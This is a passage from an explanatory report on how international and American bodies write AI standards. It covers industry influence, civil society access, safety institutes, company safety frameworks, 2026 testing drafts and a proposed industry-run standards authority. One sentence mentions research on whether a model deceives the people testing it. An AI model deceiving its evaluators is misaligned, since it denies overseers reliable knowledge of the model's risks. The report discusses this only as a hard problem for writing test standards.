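The ITU is probably more exposed to this than ISO/IEC. ITU-T can approve technical drafts without a vote, so an organised group can succeed just because others weren't paying attention. In SC 42 a draft has to win ballots, which means the other countries have to look at it. But the ITU's rules also make it easy to stop a text that people do notice. Two governments could have blocked F.748.44 at a study group meeting.

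Kerry's safeguard is that companies won't use a bad standard, but this works less well for benchmarks. A phone maker quickly finds out if a radio standard is faulty, while a government that adopts a ready-made AI test may not learn for years what the test misses. The American proposal for Resolution 214 might not have helped either, since it was aimed at governance, regulation and ethics, and a benchmark can seem purely technical. Sending more engineers would be a more direct response.

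### Whose experts?

Supporters of ISO/IEC call it expert-led and critics call it company-led, but both are mostly describing the same people. Kerry, who supports ISO/IEC, accepts that the private sector supplies the dominant share of participants in most standards work and will continue to do so, though he gives no count for SC 42 itself. SC 42's experts formally act in a personal capacity, but those whose employers pay for their time are unlikely to push for a test that their employers' products would fail.

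Large firms can afford to sit through long negotiations, and they have a motive to favour their own technology and business models. Kerry sees this in every standards body. He would bring in other participants but keep the companies, because without them standards bodies would lose the people who understand the technology. This argument is unusually strong for advanced AI, which only a handful of companies have the money and data to build. But that concentration also makes the conflict of interest unusually strong, because many of the people who know best how to test these models work for the firms that sell them.

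IEEE's disclosure rules and caps on interest groups are the clearest written procedural safeguards. Kerry wants standards bodies to publish more about who takes part and singles out SC 42, which ISO promotes as bringing together a diverse range of people. Governments have the final say in the ITU, but companies are prominent there too. Huawei, China Mobile and the French firm Thales are among the backers of the ITU's new group on verifying the identity of AI agents.

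Civil society groups have trouble participating in all of these bodies. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia. The commission doesn't write standards, so this is only indirect evidence about ITU-T. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed an open letter of protest, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups are often the quickest to hear from people whom AI has harmed. Her point is about expertise as much as fairness, because model developers who know how a system works may not know how it fails in a refugee camp.

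Formal openness doesn't solve this. Kerry thinks the main barriers are expertise and time, more than the price of membership or documents. Even large companies with standards teams struggle to follow every relevant project. A charity with one technology specialist would have to commit much of that person's time, for perhaps three years, to a single draft. A small country's national standards body faces much the same choice, and its vote is of little use if nobody there has time to read the text.

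Kerry suggests that standards bodies make important AI standards free to read, seek out people missing from the process and pass on their views. He also wants foundations to pay for civil society groups to take part. Most ambitiously, he proposes that American standards bodies, Congress and the executive branch explore creating an organisation that would represent small firms, consumers and others, and could vote on final standards. This would go further than Consumers International's liaison status in SC 42, which carries no vote. The difficulty would be deciding who appoints the representatives and who pays them. If the money came mainly from AI companies, the new organisation would have the same problem as the existing ones.

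## Can these bodies write safety standards for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety standard for these models would be an enforced standard in Cihon's sense, and it would have to describe good practice, which can change within months in this field.

To find out whether the existing bodies can do this, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed their 50 experts about a single problem, the fairness of large language models. The experts included people who write standards, people in government and business who adopt them, and people at competing institutions. This mix was important because standards-makers have a stake in the answer. One interviewee joked that some of them see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

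The interviewees generally agreed that standards could help, but they described four obstacles.

Industry groups and government institutes already publish guidance and benchmarks that work much like standards, and interviewees described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the options. Certification might give companies a reason to adopt one, but a developer may update a model soon after an auditor certifies it, so it might make more sense to certify the organisation than the model.

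Standards committees expect people to argue on technical grounds, but fairness is also a question of values. Under an American rule of thumb, hiring is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some companies also place experts on several national committees, as Microsoft did with Open XML. But bringing in more people slows the work, because newcomers reopen nearly settled questions.

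ISO's process is slow, and it needs a consensus that may not exist yet. Researchers know a fair amount about bias in a system that sorts job applicants into two groups, but they agree much less about what fairness means for a general-purpose chatbot.

Roberts and Ziosi don't present fairness as representative of all AI risks, and other risks could be easier or harder to standardize. Countries disagree more about fairness than about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent, so their values may conflict less over the worst risks. But researchers have studied bias for much longer than they have studied whether a model will deceive the people testing it. If a committee can't yet agree on how to test for bias, it will probably find it even harder to agree on how to test for deception.

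### Settled practice and detailed tests

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should work on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice has settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to quicker institutions. This means dividing the work between standards and technical specifications, which are more detailed requirements or tests. For example, an ISO/IEC standard could require a developer to test a model for bias before release, record the results and explain what it did about them. An engineering consortium such as MLCommons could write the test itself and replace it when newer models make it obsolete. Shipping containers don't need separate technical specifications, because a standard that gives their dimensions and performance is enough to build and test one.

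One reason to keep the older standards bodies is that they already have certification schemes and the trust of governments, which matter because safety rules need outside pressure. ISO had little success writing internet standards because engineers backed newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies wanted network standards anyway, so that case did not depend on the outside pressure that safety rules need.

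Roberts and Ziosi also considered ways to speed the bodies up, such as the Publicly Available Specification route that Cihon liked. They thought this would weaken the scrutiny that makes people trust ISO standards and would help companies push through their own texts. The bodies would still be slower than a consortium.

This is a sensible division of labour, but how strict a standard is depends largely on the detailed test. A rule such as "test for dangerous capabilities before release" is close to meaningless if the test is easy. If a consortium of developers writes the test, the companies decide how hard it is for their own models to pass. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, could write it instead, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties to the standards bodies appeared weak.

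### Which countries should the institutes work with?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how the institutes could contribute more. The institutes have technical staff and government backing, and unlike ISO and IEC, they don't rely on selling documents for income. The paper rates three groups of countries on how fast they could write and revise standards (responsiveness), how widely others would accept the results (legitimacy) and how much they know (expertise).

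| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

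At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten mostly rich countries and the European Union signed a statement backing international AI standards. These signatories are similar enough to move quickly, but China and others might reject rules they had no part in writing. Talks between the United States and China could build trust between the two leading AI powers, but they would probably be private and leave out most other countries, as well as companies and civil society.

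The paper rates SC 42 low on expertise because its members are general standards organisations that mostly gather views from people in their own countries, and it warns that this exposes them to capture by industry. Each country has only one seat, so a safety institute could take part only by advising its national body or supplying an expert to a working group.

These ratings are judgements, and the legitimacy column is a little odd. The paper allows for a version with only the United States and China, so two countries could get a higher rating than eleven signatories that include one of them. That makes sense if legitimacy depends mainly on acceptance by the countries building the most advanced AI. The higher rating would mean little to Malawi's health ministry, which has no seat in either group.

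The paper doesn't ask governments to pick one group. For example, the signatories could write a testing standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42. But most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this.

The two best-known institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests frontier models, but according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, some of the people planning a new industry body doubt that CAISI has enough resources for the job. The paper's suggested Chinese counterparts include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is also promoting the ITU's benchmark for foundation models.

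### How close are the companies' own rules?

Several developers have written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with existing risk-management standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

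An organisation that follows these standards decides how much risk is acceptable, looks for risks, and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It then compares the estimates with that limit and decides what to do. The company frameworks usually start with a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They set a capability threshold for each and rely heavily on tests to see whether a model has crossed it.

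Suppose a model passes two-thirds of a lab's hacking tests. Under the lab's framework, that result might call for stronger safeguards. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the lab would also have to work out what the result means for the likelihood and severity of real attacks. Ziosi and colleagues found that labs' frameworks tend to leave this link unclear.

The aviation industry defines acceptable risk numerically, as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The AI companies' thresholds mostly describe scenarios to avoid, and it's unclear whether the same level represents the same amount of risk in biology as in cybersecurity.

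The companies' frameworks are ahead of the standards in other respects. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly address. Some use a quick check for warning signs to decide when a model needs a full evaluation, and some call for outsiders to stress-test the model. The standards also start from a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has more than one.

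Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A standards body could probably codify much of their list now, by requiring a company to name who is responsible, justify its thresholds, reassess the risk after adding safeguards and record how it reached its decision. Roberts and Ziosi think these bodies are good at writing this kind of process standard. But a committee can't settle by consensus how a test score translates into a probability of catastrophe before someone has done the research.

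### The drafts of 2026

At SC 42's April 2026 meeting, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which scores models on the same tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that the aim is to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's media and technology regulator, warned that standard-setting couldn't "afford to move at a glacial pace".

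By May the project had an editor, James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, who was a lead author of the Oxford memo on safety frameworks. He also leads a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). ISO and IEC use preliminary work items for topics that aren't mature enough for a formal project, so a finished standard is probably a long way off.

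The timetable for ISO/IEC 42119-8 looks slow for the models it is meant to test. On the full route, the comment and voting periods take at least 26 weeks, on top of drafting. As Roberts and Ziosi point out, developers update large language models frequently, so the models the drafters had in mind at the start may be out of date by the time the standard appears.

This comparison is a bit unfair, because a good method can outlast the models it was first used on. A rule that testers must record how many attempts they made, and with what tools, should still be useful in 2029, while a fixed list of harmful prompts might be out of date within a month. So whether ISO/IEC 42119-8 can keep up depends on how much of it describes the method rather than particular tests.

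The American project is closer to the frameworks that companies already use. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards developer, was working on a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process and address threats such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons. ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The result would be an American standard, but ANSI casts the US vote in SC 42 and could propose it there.

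The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, writes a "zero draft" of a standard with public input before the formal process begins, which should save a committee some time. The Frontier Model Forum is a prominent supporter of the project. Its mandate includes supporting standards development, and its website names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it welcomed NIST's work on AI testing.

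The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said that the INCITS standard "will ensure that frontier AI risk management keeps pace with the technology itself." That is an ambitious promise for a consensus process. The Forum's support makes developers more likely to contribute what they know, but it also gives them an early chance to shape the rules they would follow.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It doesn't require them to follow any particular standard, so a company could mention the INCITS standard, explain why it prefers its own method and still comply.

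### Would a new body do better?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new US-based standards body. It would write the tests for frontier models, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on the national security tests. Developers would share a model 30 days before release. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

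Foreign developers would have to comply if they wanted American customers. Hassabis hoped the American tests would be a starting point for shared international standards. If so, ISO/IEC might still turn them into a global standard, but other countries would join after the main technical choices had been made. He also expected industry to provide most of the body's money, which would help pay for engineers and computing power but leave the body dependent on the companies it tests.

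His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The version they are now planning, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

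The new authority would decide which models count as frontier models, set standards for reporting incidents and for testing models before release, and certify outside auditors. Li reports that the planners hadn't settled whether it would run tests itself, how it would share the work with CAISI or who could become a member. They didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models.

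The comparison with FINRA overstates the new authority's standing. US brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out the new authority's enforcement powers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

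The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He runs a competitor, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair. IEEE limits each interest group to a third of the ballot, and ISO/IEC gives every member country a vote. A body that three companies design for themselves would need a comparable safeguard before their competitors had much reason to trust it.

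The White House has taken a looser approach. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory framework. President Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In early December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

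This is far quicker than a formal standards process. The deadline for hiring auditors is about three months after the commitment, roughly the length of a single enquiry ballot in ISO/IEC. But auditors who check a company against its own policy can tell whether it kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. A finished INCITS or ISO/IEC standard could give them external criteria to check against.

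OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September, and the company has asked the US government to lead a global push for standards on AI systems that improve themselves. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

An American-led effort would have easier access to the companies with the most experience of frontier models, but it's unclear why Chinese developers would accept its rules for models they don't sell in the United States. A global organisation would have a stronger claim to speak for everyone but, like the ITU, would have difficulty getting so many governments to agree. American and Chinese experts already work together in SC 42, so it could help turn one side's tests into a standard the other might accept. It would probably need to start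 with tests already in use, since it works too slowly to develop its own.
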